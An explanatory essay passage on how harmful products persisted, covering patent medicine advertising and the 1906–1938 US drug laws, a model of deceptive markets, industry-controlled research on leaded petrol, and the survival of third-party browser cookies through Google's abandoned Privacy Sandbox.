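Cheney later told a Kansas editor that the clause was an ordinary precaution. He advertised in over 500 Kansas newspapers on three-year contracts, at about $8,000 a year in total, so a ban could have left him owing $24,000 for useless advertisements. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it does not explain the letters. He had also told his colleagues that the plan "throws the responsibility on the newspapers", and some of them wanted to keep it out of the published minutes.

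North Dakota was the first state to pass a labelling law over this opposition. The companion article credits the state's small country newspapers, whose editors usually sold the advertising themselves and were harder to pressure. The Proprietary Association then voted to withdraw all its members' advertising from the state's newspapers. Its members hoped that a year of lost income would persuade the editors to support repeal and warn newspapers elsewhere. Adams reports that they also resolved to stop selling their medicines in North Dakota.

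One of the four tests for lock-in is how hard it is to leave. Makers could have stopped lying at any time, with no network effect or specialised equipment to prevent them. Leaving was much harder for the newspapers, and the public depended on them to find out about the fraud.

### Why competitors kept quiet

Newspapers' silence does not fully explain why no maker tried to win customers by exposing the others. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) offers an explanation based on a simple model. Several firms sell the same product at a visible price plus a hidden charge that buyers cannot avoid. Buyers ignore the hidden charge unless a firm reveals it, and any firm can reveal every firm's charge to all buyers at no cost.

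Suppose that ten sellers share a market equally. The product costs 10 to make, and buyers think it is worth 15. The visible price is 10 and the hidden charge is 6. Each seller makes a profit of 6 per customer and serves a tenth of all buyers, so it earns 0.6 per buyer in the market.

If they are right, a seller can reveal the hidden charges and offer the product for 15 in total. The other sellers charge 16, which is more than the product is worth, so the honest seller takes the whole market and earns up to 5 per buyer. That is far more than 0.6, so some seller will reveal the charges. Once buyers understand the prices, competition pushes the total price down to the cost of 10, and the extra profit disappears.

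Now suppose the product is really worth only 8. Buyers who learn this will pay at most 8 for something that costs 10 to make, so a seller who reveals it loses its own sales along with everyone else's. The seller does better to keep quiet and earn 0.6.

| True worth | Profit per buyer from keeping quiet | Profit per buyer from revealing | Result with ten sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | up to 5 | Deception collapses |
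| 11 | 0.6 | up to 1 | Deception collapses |
| 8 | 0.6 | none | Deception lasts |

The case of 11 sellers shows why the number of sellers can matter. With only five, each would earn 1.2 by keeping quiet but only 1 by revealing the deception, so the deception would last. More competition helps when a product is worth more than it costs to make, but when it is worth less, even a thousand sellers would all keep quiet.

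In general, a deceptive equilibrium exists when every seller satisfies

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

Here s is the seller's market share, f is the lowest visible price firms can charge, a is the largest possible hidden charge, and c is the cost of making the product. The product's true worth is v, and u is the benefit a buyer gets from not buying, which is zero in the example. The left side is the profit from keeping quiet, and the right side is the most a seller could earn by revealing.

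The cases of 15 and 11 meet the other conditions in the paper, but the case of 8 needs an extra assumption. In the basic model, buyers are mistaken only about the price, and nobody would pay a visible price of 10 for something they knew was worth 8. Lowering the visible price to 7 and raising the hidden charge to 9 would solve this and leave each seller's profit at 0.6. Another solution is to let buyers overestimate the product's value, as in the example, which Heidhues and colleagues allow for in a footnote. This second version is closer to patent medicines, whose buyers were badly mistaken about what they were getting.

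The most important assumption is that something stops the visible price from falling too far. Without that floor, sellers would compete by cutting the visible price from 10 to 4. They would still hide the charge of 6, but buyers would pay only 10 in total, and sellers would make no profit from the deception.

The medicine trade had something like a price floor. Adams reports that some makers forced newspapers to refuse advertisements from shops that cut prices. But this only loosely matches the model. The model's floor is no higher than the cost of production, whereas Peruna sold for more than five times its cost. Most of the profit came from the visible price, which customers were willing to pay because they believed in the cure. In both cases, the reason for keeping quiet is that the truth would destroy demand for the whole product.

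High margins did not necessarily make the sellers rich. One maker, Dr Humphreys, said that the trade spent a third to a half of its receipts on advertising. Heidhues and colleagues point out that firms in a deceptive market may spend all their gross profits promoting the inferior product.

They also find that a better alternative can protect a deception, because customers who learn the truth switch to the alternative and the firm that told them gains nothing. An honest maker of a catarrh cure would have sent its customers to a doctor or to bed rest. Well-informed buyers do not help either when a product is worth less than it costs to make, because they stay away and the sellers keep profiting from everyone else.

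Heidhues and colleagues assume that revealing the truth is free and reaches everyone, which they call unrealistically extreme. They chose this assumption to show that firms may keep quiet even when telling the truth is very easy. In the medicine trade, it was difficult. A rich businessman in St. Louis tried to pay newspapers across the country to reprint a magazine's exposé as an advertisement, but only a few obscure Texas papers ran it. The Economical Drug Company, a cut-rate shop in Chicago, put up a window sign calling patent medicines worthless, and its staff told customers they were wasting their money. Patent medicines still made up a third of its business, compared with about two-thirds at an average small drugstore. The warnings may have put off some customers, although a cut-rate shop may already have sold a different mix of goods.

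An honest maker would also have struggled to prove it was telling the truth. One company said it had nothing to hide and printed its formula on every bottle, but the list of familiar herbs and drugs ended in "etc." A board of pharmacy found that the unlisted ingredients included cocaine, at 3.76 percent.

### Analysis and exposure

Chemists could identify many of these ingredients long before any law required makers to disclose them. Government chemists analysed opium in 1873, according to *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (Janssen, 1981), a history by the official historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But health departments often failed to get their results to the public. New York City's chemists found dangerous amounts of cocaine in several catarrh powders, but the department withheld the analyses for more than two years. In one western state, a health official could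 find only one newspaper willing to print his analyses, and it stopped after two instalments.

National magazines published the exposés that local newspapers had not. The Ladies' Home Journal was doing so by 1904, and Collier's began Adams's series in October 1905. Collier's printed the red-clause contracts with the analyses, so readers could see what the bottles contained and why their local newspapers had not told them. Meanwhile, the American Medical Association set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to investigate the medicines that makers advertised to doctors.

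Criticism had already forced some changes at Liquozone. The company's lawyers suspended its advertising, withdrew the testimonials and dropped the claim that the product was liquid oxygen. The new advertisements no longer promised a cure, but they printed "I'm well because of Liquozone" in huge type above a list of diseases that Adams found to be longer than the old one.

### The laws of 1906 to 1938

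Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to the FDA's *Part I*, an official account of the 1906 Act. The final push for a law came from outside the medicine trade, when Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* revealed filthy conditions in Chicago's meat-packing plants. President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on 30 June 1906.

The Act required labels to state how much alcohol, opium, cocaine, heroin and seven other dangerous substances a medicine contained. It also prohibited false or misleading labels. Makers did not need approval before selling a medicine, and they could keep using the eleven substances if they disclosed them. In 1914, the American Medical Association found that Lydia Pinkham's compound was still 20 percent alcohol, as Adams had reported nine years earlier.

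Some makers' advertisements presented the Act as an unofficial government endorsement, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP). One of its examples is an advertisement for a syrup of pine tar "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act".

The same guarantee appeared on the labels of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". Federal prosecutors charged Johnson with shipping medicines that he knew would not cure cancer as the labels implied. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover such claims, even if they were false. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the ban on false statements applied to a medicine's identity, possibly including its strength and purity, but not to its effects. He pointed out that the Act's specific examples of misbranding all concerned identity. He added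 that Congress had left decisions about misbranding to the government's Bureau of Chemistry, which made sense for questions about ingredients but "hardly so as to medical effects".

The government had argued that cure-all claims were the trade's main form of misbranding, and that the provision would be nearly useless for patent medicines if it didn't cover them. Three justices dissented. After the ruling, a maker who listed the alcohol accurately could still claim on the same label that the medicine cured cancer. The law now covered only what chemical analysis could show, which was what a medicine contained and not whether it worked.

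In 1912 Congress passed an amendment that prohibited false claims of cure, but only if the maker intended to deceive, so the government had to prove what a seller believed. Janssen writes that a defendant could escape by showing that he believed in his remedy, and that this weakness lasted for 26 years. Prosecutors would have needed evidence like Hartman's remarks to Adams, and few sellers would have been so frank. According to the FDA's account, the government lost several cases over egregious products, although seizures of misbranded and adulterated drugs increased in the 1920s and 1930s. The amendment also did not apply to advertising, according to *History of Federal Regulation*, published on a website critical of the FDA, so makers could still use newspaper advertisements to make claims that were no longer safe to print on a bottle.

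The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 let the government stop a false claim without proving that the seller intended fraud. It also required makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Industry and advertisers had fought the bill for five years, and it passed only after a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, had killed more than 100 people. Congress did not require makers to prove that a drug worked until 1962. By 1981, Janssen writes, thousands of prescription drug products had left the market or changed their labels.

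Patent medicines were declining well before 1938. AIHP attributes their decline to a political and moral backlash that benefited the pharmaceutical industry, and describes campaigns by doctors and pharmacists against self-medication. The laws therefore explain only part of the decline, and customers who gave up patent medicines had alternatives.

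## Leaded petrol: when industry controlled the measurements

Lead from petrol built up slowly in people who had no obvious symptoms, so its harm was much harder to detect than the alcohol in Peruna, which any competent chemist could measure in a shop-bought bottle. For about forty years, the companies that sold the lead also paid for nearly all the research on whether it was dangerous.

### Why General Motors chose lead

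In the early 1920s General Motors wanted engines that compressed their fuel more tightly, which got more power and mileage from each gallon. Ordinary petrol burned too abruptly in such engines, a fault called knock. On 9 December 1921, researchers under Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead would stop it.

They already knew that alcohol also prevented engine knock. Two months earlier Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol, and he told fellow engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In *ETHYL*, a history of the rivalry between lead and alcohol as additives, Kovarik (2003) equates the effect of three grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon with that of a pint and a half of ethanol. The two also performed almost equally in government engine tests in 1933,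 but officials never published the results.

Lead was cheap, at about a penny a gallon, and it promised large profits. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that in March 1923 Midgley calculated that General Motors could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors could patent the use of lead in fuel and license it, whereas any distillery could make ethanol, so no company could hope to control it. Oil companies also had little reason to want a 20 percent ethanol blend, which would have replaced a fifth of the petrol in every tank. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and they kept the word "lead" out of its name. Patents are only part of the explanation, because General Motors had patented some of the alternatives too, as *A century of tragedy* (Kovarik, 2021)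 points out.

Ethanol had drawbacks. Midgley estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, and blends could separate if water got into them. Kettering objected that replacing petrol with alcohol would take more than half of the country's farmland, but a blend was enough to stop knock. Kovarik calculates from the company's own figures that a 20 percent blend would have used about nine percent of the grain and sugar crops.

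Lead seems to have begun as a stopgap. According to a legal history compiled in 1936 by DuPont, a chemical company that part-owned General Motors, the car maker expected oil to run short in about 25 years. It wanted high-compression engines in general use by then so that it could switch them to alcohol. But new oil fields opened in the late 1920s, and lead stayed in use. By April 1925, Midgley was already telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available.

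### The deaths and the conference

In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's new lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began hallucinating and became violent, and five died within days. Men had also died at plants run by General Motors and DuPont. Death counts for the three sites range from at least 11, in Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, to 19, in Kovarik's article. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol.

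General Motors had already paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Bureau had agreed to send its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for "comments, criticism and approval", and to write "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau announced that the public was in no danger. Other scientists objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, noted that it had kept the cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not accumulate as it might in a street.

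The Surgeon General, who headed the United States Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records him telling the delegates that no federal law would let his agency restrict the additive even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated that someone on a busy street would inhale half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He cited an authority who thought one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

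Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who advised the Ethyl Corporation, answered that the company cared about facts and not opinions. He promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, it would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof of harm should stop it. A doctor who had treated the poisoned workers wanted the product kept off the market until someone had shown it was safe.

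The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of medical professors investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men. Among garage workers, 46 percent of the 57 exposed to leaded petrol had red blood cell damage of a kind lead can cause, compared with 24 percent of the 21 not exposed. With groups this small, the difference could have been chance, which was a good reason to run a larger study. None of the garage workers or drivers had outward symptoms of lead poisoning, and in January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said the investigation must continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and sales resumed that spring.

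### The Kehoe rule

Kehoe's 1925 position that lead should be treated as safe until someone showed that it did harm became the working rule. How well this rule protects the public depends on who looks for the harm. The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to open a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed while serving as Ethyl's medical director. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors carried out and paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead over the next forty years.

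Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body gets rid of it, and that it is harmless below a certain threshold, with the public far below that level. As evidence, he compared people who worked with lead to people he believed did not. His first comparison group was men with other jobs at the same Dayton plant, and critics pointed out that they were breathing lead too. He then found lead in farming villagers outside Mexico City as well and concluded that it was normal. But the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead, as Needleman (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*.

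A contaminated comparison group can hide even a large effect. Suppose people naturally carry 1 unit of lead, the supposedly unexposed group carries 90, and the exposed workers carry 100. The study will report a difference of 10, when the workers are 99 units above the natural level. If 90 units is already harmful, both groups will be harmed and their condition will look normal.

Other scientists had questioned the idea of normal lead from the start. Joseph Aub of Harvard told the 1925 conference that his group had found no lead in the bones of 10 out of 26 amputees. His methods would have missed small amounts, but his results were hard to reconcile with Kehoe's. Nobody outside the industry had the money to settle the question.

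The rule also protected leaded petrol from its competitors. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered rival sellers to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe". Almost all the research at the time came from its seller. Patent medicine makers had kept quiet about each other's products because it was profitable, but here a government agency forbade competitors to warn customers.

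### What Patterson and Needleman measured

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He was using the lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but his samples kept showing too much lead. He traced the excess to the air, the water, his chemicals and his own hair. So he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where researchers wore gowns and masks. He then used it to find out how much lead the environment had contained before people began mining it, analysing mummies from before the iron age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and Greenland ice, whose layers can be dated.

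In 1965 Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Needleman says modern bodies held 100 times the natural amount, while Needleman and Gee give 600 in one place and 100 in another. Even at the lower figure, Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. Patterson proposed calling modern levels "typical" and keeping the word "natural" for levels before pollution. He thought typical levels probably made people ill, because he saw no reason why a poison should have no effect until it reached some threshold, but his measurements did not show this.

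The journal sent the paper to Kehoe for review, and he recommended publication so that it could be "faced and demolished". In a letter to Needleman, Patterson later wrote that visitors from Ethyl had tried to "buy me out" with research money, and that after he refused, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him fired. The timing alone does not prove that Ethyl was responsible. When the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on airborne lead in 1970, it made Kehoe a consultant and left Patterson out, but it appointed Patterson to its next panel, which reported in 1980.

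Herbert Needleman, the psychiatrist who wrote that history, had produced much of the evidence of harm himself. Around 1970, federal money became available for research on children and lead for the first time since 1925. Needleman used it to collect milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren, because teeth are a better record of past exposure than blood. In 1979 he reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored about 5 points lower on IQ tests, on average, after he had allowed for differences such as social class.

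A 5-point drop in average IQ, which industry representatives called small, has a large effect at the extremes. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of children score below 70 and the same share above 130. Taking 5 points off every score raises the share below 70 to 4.8 percent and lowers the share above 130 to 1.0 percent.

Critics also objected, correctly, that no study of this kind can allow for every difference between families, but researchers in other countries found the same pattern. A later analysis combined data from seven groups of children and linked a rise in blood lead from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre with a loss of 6 IQ points. In the 1960s, US health officials did not consider a child's level elevated until it reached 60 micrograms per decilitre.

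In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the charge. In 1991 he faced another inquiry, through the National Institutes of Health, and it also cleared him. Kovarik traces the suggestion for that inquiry to a law firm that represented Ethyl.

### How lead came out of petrol

The first decisive push against leaded petrol came mainly from limits on other pollutants, not from concern for children. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three of these pollutants by 90 percent. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, decided to do this with catalytic converters. These clean exhaust by passing it over platinum, which lead ruins, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. EPA medical officers still pushed for a separate rule based on health, because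 they feared that lead would return if someone found a substitute for platinum.

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of their petrol in steps, from 1.7 grams a gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and an appeals court panel struck down the limits in 1974. The full court restored them in 1976, holding that the law let the agency act before it had proof of actual harm. The decision reversed the Kehoe rule for lead in petrol.

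The opponents also used the oil crisis to argue their case. The EPA estimated that removing lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. An industry advertisement in the New York Times put the loss at a million barrels, more than thirty times as much. Almost everyone had forgotten the earlier fight of the 1920s. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the 1974 case knew about it, so they argued without Henderson's warnings or the record of ethanol fuels. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called it the first law of its kind, although the paper had itself covered the bans of the 1920s.

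Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in US petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. This gave regulators evidence that no one had been able to collect in 1925.

| Year | Average blood lead in US children (micrograms per decilitre) |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13.7 |
| 1991 | 3.2 |
| 2000 | 2.0 |

Manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans during these years, so petrol does not account for the whole decline. The EPA tightened its limit to 0.1 grams of lead a gallon in January 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. The European Community required every member state to sell unleaded petrol by October 1989, and most leaded petrol became illegal there in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

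### Cheap and effective, or locked in?

A simpler explanation for why leaded petrol lasted so long is that lead was a cheap additive that worked. Agrol, an ethanol blend on sale in the American Midwest in the 1930s, cost drivers the same as leaded petrol but cost dealers an extra penny a gallon to handle, and its factory had closed by 1939. Price also mattered during the move to unleaded petrol. Germany used taxes to make unleaded the cheaper fuel in 1986, and by 1995 unleaded had over 80 percent of the German market, compared with less than 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal.

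Ethyl also refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices or put alcohol or benzene in their other fuels, until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940. Decades later, two former executives of Octel, a British maker of the additive, were convicted of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Some of the refiners who chose lead also profited from selling it. The oil companies that owned most of New Zealand's only refinery were major shareholders in Octel, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*.

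Lead was also cheap only because its price left out the damage it did. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health-care savings from removing it were more than ten times the cost of switching. By that estimate, at least once the harm was known, leaded petrol was a remediable error of the kind that Liebowitz and Margolis accept as a market failure.

The cars and refineries built around leaded petrol were a weaker barrier to removing lead than its defenders claimed. Henderson had predicted in 1925 that by the time the government recognised the danger, drivers would own large numbers of cars that could run on nothing else. Older cars did keep leaded petrol on sale, and 40 percent of US petrol was still leaded in 1985. Yet Germany cut the permitted lead content by three-quarters between 1972 and 1976, before its cars had catalytic converters. Industry had forecast a heavy cost to the German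 economy, but a later study found that the cost was insignificant. Refiners elsewhere could probably have made similar cuts.

That leaves control of the research as the best explanation for the decades before 1970. Governments had little reason to make refiners pay for a change while almost all the published evidence indicated that lead was harmless. It is harder to judge how much effect the new evidence had by itself, because it arrived at about the same time as the catalytic converter. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the European part of Needleman and Gee's account, asks what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that worked with leaded petrol.

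Equipment has been a much stronger barrier in aviation. A Navy officer told the 1925 conference that leaded fuel was the only satisfactory kind for aircraft. The US ban of 1996 exempted planes, and many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in 2026. A 2024 law generally requires US airports that already sold leaded fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless an approved unleaded replacement becomes available first.

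## Third-party cookies: a tracking method that outlived the standard against it

Engineers described the danger of third-party cookies in early 1996, when online advertising networks barely existed. A year later they published a standard that required browsers to block these cookies unless the user chose otherwise. In late 2026 Google's Chrome, the most widely used browser, still accepts them by default.

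### How a cookie follows a reader

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives a browser to store and send back later. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, does not link one page request to the next. With HTTP alone, an online shop would lose track of a customer's basket whenever the customer opened another page. Lou Montulli, a programmer at Netscape, designed cookies to solve this problem, and they first appeared in the company's browser in September 1994.

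A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, or to closely related sites, so a shop cannot read a newspaper's cookies. But a single page often contains material from several companies' servers, and each of them can set a cookie of its own. Suppose that a newspaper and an online pharmacy both show adverts from the same network:

1. A reader opens an article about back pain. The browser fetches the article from the newspaper and the advert from the network.
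2. The network sends the advert with a cookie that reads "id=7431". It also learns which page the advert is for, so it records that browser 7431 opened the article.
3. The next day the reader looks at painkillers on the pharmacy's site. The browser asks the network for another advert and sends back "id=7431".
4. The network adds the pharmacy page to the record it started at the newspaper.

The network's cookie is called a third-party cookie because the network is neither the reader nor the site the reader chose to visit. The record doesn't include the reader's name, but if the reader later gives it to a site that shares it with the network, the network can link the whole history to that person.

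This kind of tracking has increasing returns. A network on two sites can connect visits to one pair of sites, a network on ten can connect 45 pairs, and a network on a thousand can connect almost 500,000. Each site that joins makes the profiles more useful for choosing adverts on all the others.

### The standard of 1997

In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, asked a small group to standardise how websites remember their visitors. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, and Montulli was a member. Two months later Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, persuaded the others that third parties could use cookies to build profiles of people's browsing, and that Europeans in particular would object. He had worked this out in theory, and the group knew little or nothing about advertising networks. DoubleClick, which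 became one of the largest, was a month old.

The standard came out in February 1997 as RFC 2109, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997). It distinguished requests that users can check beforehand from requests that browsers make automatically, such as those for images in a page. For automatic requests, it required browsers to refuse cookies from unrelated sites. Browsers could offer a setting that lifted this restriction, but only if the setting was off by default.

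The group had essentially finished the text by July 1996, but the IETF's procedures took another seven months. By then advertising networks were common, and some depended on third-party cookies to choose adverts. In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick objected that 99 percent of people would never change the default, so blocking by default was practically a ban. He was probably right about people's habits. In 2001 the web analytics firm WebSideStory reported that users had rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies in over a billion page views. But because people so rarely changed the default, setting browsers to accept cookies also settled the matter for nearly everyone.

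Supporters of the rule replied that it threatened one business model, not advertising itself, because an ad network could still choose adverts to suit the page. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the two main browsers, left third-party cookies on anyway. Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses that ran websites. Kristol thought they left the cookies on because those customers wanted targeted advertising.

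The standard also had a technical fault, because Microsoft's browser misread cookies in the new format. That was a good reason to delay the format, but either company could still have blocked third-party cookies in the old one. Netscape added a setting to block them but left it off by default. A revised standard in October 2000 kept the rule, and the main browser makers largely ignored that too.

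Collingridge expected early regulators to lack evidence of harm, which was partly true here. When people asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any privacy violation, he had to say no. Three years later it emerged that DoubleClick, which was merging with a marketing database company, had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge. But the engineers had identified the danger correctly. They couldn't enforce their standard, because companies follow IETF standards voluntarily. Third-party cookies were popular in 1997 but hardly locked in, because two companies could have stopped most of the tracking by changing a default.

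### What consent banners achieved

In 2009 the European Union amended its electronic privacy rules to require websites to get a user's consent before storing or reading cookies, except those needed for a service the user has asked for. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, set a stricter standard for valid consent. These rules left browsers' default settings unchanged and made websites responsible for asking, so people now see consent banners on many sites.

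Researchers can check whether sites respect a visitor's answer to the cookie banner, because a browser records every cookie it receives. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, ran a program on a server in Europe that opened the 10,000 most popular websites in Chrome every week from June 2025 to January 2026. It recorded cookies before answering the banner, after accepting and after refusing.

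The program accepted cookies on about 44 percent of the sites it reached but refused them on only about 28 percent. The researchers examined 50 of the failed refusals by hand and found that nearly half of those sites had no banner. Others required several separate choices, had no option to refuse, or charged for refusing. France's data protection authority requires sites to make refusing as simple as accepting.

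After the program accepted cookies, third parties set ordinary tracking-capable cookies on about 70 percent of sites. After it refused, they still set long-lasting cookies on more than 40 percent, about the same share as before it clicked anything. LinkedIn and Google's DoubleClick were among the companies that did so most often.

These percentages come from different groups of sites, so the gap between them does not measure exactly how much refusing helps. Some of the cookies may have harmless uses, and Grib and colleagues do not judge whether any broke the law. Still, a person who refuses cookies would not expect a result similar to that of ignoring the banner. The consent rules gave people a right to refuse, but left it to be enforced site by site.

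### Safari and Firefox

Two browser makers did what the 1997 standard specified, or something close to it. Apple's Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. Mozilla's Firefox lets third parties set cookies but partitions them, keeping a separate store for each site the user visits. The network in the earlier example could still give the reader "id=7431" at the newspaper, but Firefox would not send that cookie back at the pharmacy. The network would have to issue a new number there and could not use the cookies to link the two visits. Mozilla introduced this protection in 2021 and now applies it by default.

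When Grib and colleagues repeated their test in Firefox, third parties set partitioned cookies on about the same share of sites as they set ordinary ones in Chrome. About 2.5 percent of sites seemed to be exceptions, but the ones the researchers checked came from services that use two web addresses, such as zoom.us and zoom.com. Sites still worked in Firefox and advertising companies were still active on them, but the companies could no longer use the partitioned cookies to connect one site with another.

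Safari and Firefox therefore show that a browser can block third-party cookies without breaking the web. They are weaker evidence of what blocking would cost if every browser did it. While Chrome accepts these cookies, advertisers can pay more to reach its users, which lets websites recover some of the revenue they lose on other browsers. Blocking cookies doesn't end tracking, because companies can try to recognise a browser from its internet address or technical characteristics.

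### Google's promise and the UK investigation

In January 2020 Google announced that it planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. In the announcement, reproduced in radioinfo's *Building a more private web*, Google aimed to do this within two years, but only once its replacement tools, known as the Privacy Sandbox, had met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. Apple and Mozilla had not made their changes depend on satisfying advertisers.

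The tools moved some of the work of advertising into the browser. One, called Topics, had Chrome work out a person's broad interests from recent browsing and tell advertisers a few of them, occasionally adding a random one. Another, Protected Audience, let advertisers show adverts to people who had visited their sites before. Chrome stored the list of possible advertisers and ran the auction for the advert, so no outside company needed to follow the person. A third reported whether adverts led to purchases without identifying the buyer across sites. Researchers found weaknesses in several of the designs. For example, a company that collected someone's topics over many weeks might be able to recognise that person.

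Google's rivals worried that it both made the browser and sold advertising, and that it held a great deal of data from its own services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a case in January 2021, according to its *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*. The CMA (2025) later said it had been concerned that Google might take tracking away from its competitors while keeping it for itself, use its control of Chrome to favour its own advertising services, and deny users a real choice about how it used their data.

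In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google and closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google agreed to consult other companies, test the tools, and limit its use of personal data in advertising once the cookies were gone. It also agreed not to design the tools in its own favour. Google could still remove the cookies, but the commitments gave the CMA a say in how it did so.

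### Testing the replacements

Google ran the main tests in Chrome in the first half of 2024. It switched third-party cookies off in about 1 percent of browsers. Three-quarters of these had the new tools, and the rest did not. Advertising companies compared the results with those from another 1 percent of browsers, where they used cookies as usual. They could also join a larger test in which cookies stayed on but participants agreed not to use them.

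The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports that publishers earned about 30 percent less per advert shown without third-party cookies, even with the Privacy Sandbox tools. PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results* reports that in Google's own tests, publisher revenue fell by 27 percent on Google Ad Manager and 15 percent on AdSense, Google's two services for publishers.

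Thirty percent is a reasonable estimate of what a publisher would lose by giving up cookies while others kept them, but it may overstate what publishers as a whole would lose if everyone gave them up. Few companies took part in the tests, some of the tools improved afterward, and the CMA expected wider use to help. An advertiser in a small test can also move its budget to the 99 percent of browsers that still have cookies, which it could not do if every browser lost them.

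The tests also gave the competition concern some support, with some evidence that advertising on Google's own sites would lose less than its business of placing adverts on other companies' sites. But YouTube, one of the two Google sites tested, lost more than search, and its losses were within the range for outside advertising companies.

### From delay to retreat

Google missed its 2022 target for removing third-party cookies and postponed the removal several times. Winaero's *Google Turns off Key Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (2025) attributes the delays to resistance from advertisers and low use of the new tools. In April 2024 the CMA (2024) agreed to another delay so that the two sides could resolve outstanding problems and consider the test results. Google then aimed to begin the removal in early 2025, if it could satisfy the CMA's remaining concerns.

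Each delay probably made the next one more likely, with expectations strengthening lock-in as Arthur said they could. Suppose adopting the new tools costs an advertising company £1 million, and saves it £3 million if Chrome removes cookies but nothing if it doesn't. The investment is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of removal is greater than one in three. A company that has watched several deadlines pass may put the chance lower and decide to wait. If most companies wait, the industry is unprepared when the next deadline arrives, and removal would do more damage.

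On 22 July 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies for everyone and said Chrome would instead prompt users to choose whether to allow them. Google (2024) still told developers to expect a significant increase in traffic without these cookies. The CMA said its competition concerns remained. By early 2025 advertising companies had paused their tests and wanted stronger reasons to invest, according to PPC Land's *Inside Google's Q1 2025 Privacy Sandbox report*. On 22 April 2025 Google dropped the prompt. Users could still block third-party cookies in Chrome's settings, and its private browsing mode, Incognito, already blocked them by default.

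The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025, reasoning that its concerns had depended on Google removing third-party cookies, which was no longer going to happen. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, partly because they feared that Google might change its mind again. MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* reports that Movement for an Open Web, the group whose complaint had started the case, called the outcome a victory.

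On the same day, Google announced it would retire most of the replacement tools, including Topics and Protected Audience. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) cited low adoption and industry feedback about the tools' expected value. Google kept a few, including a version of the partitioned cookies that Firefox uses, but Chrome partitions a third party's cookies only if that party opts in.

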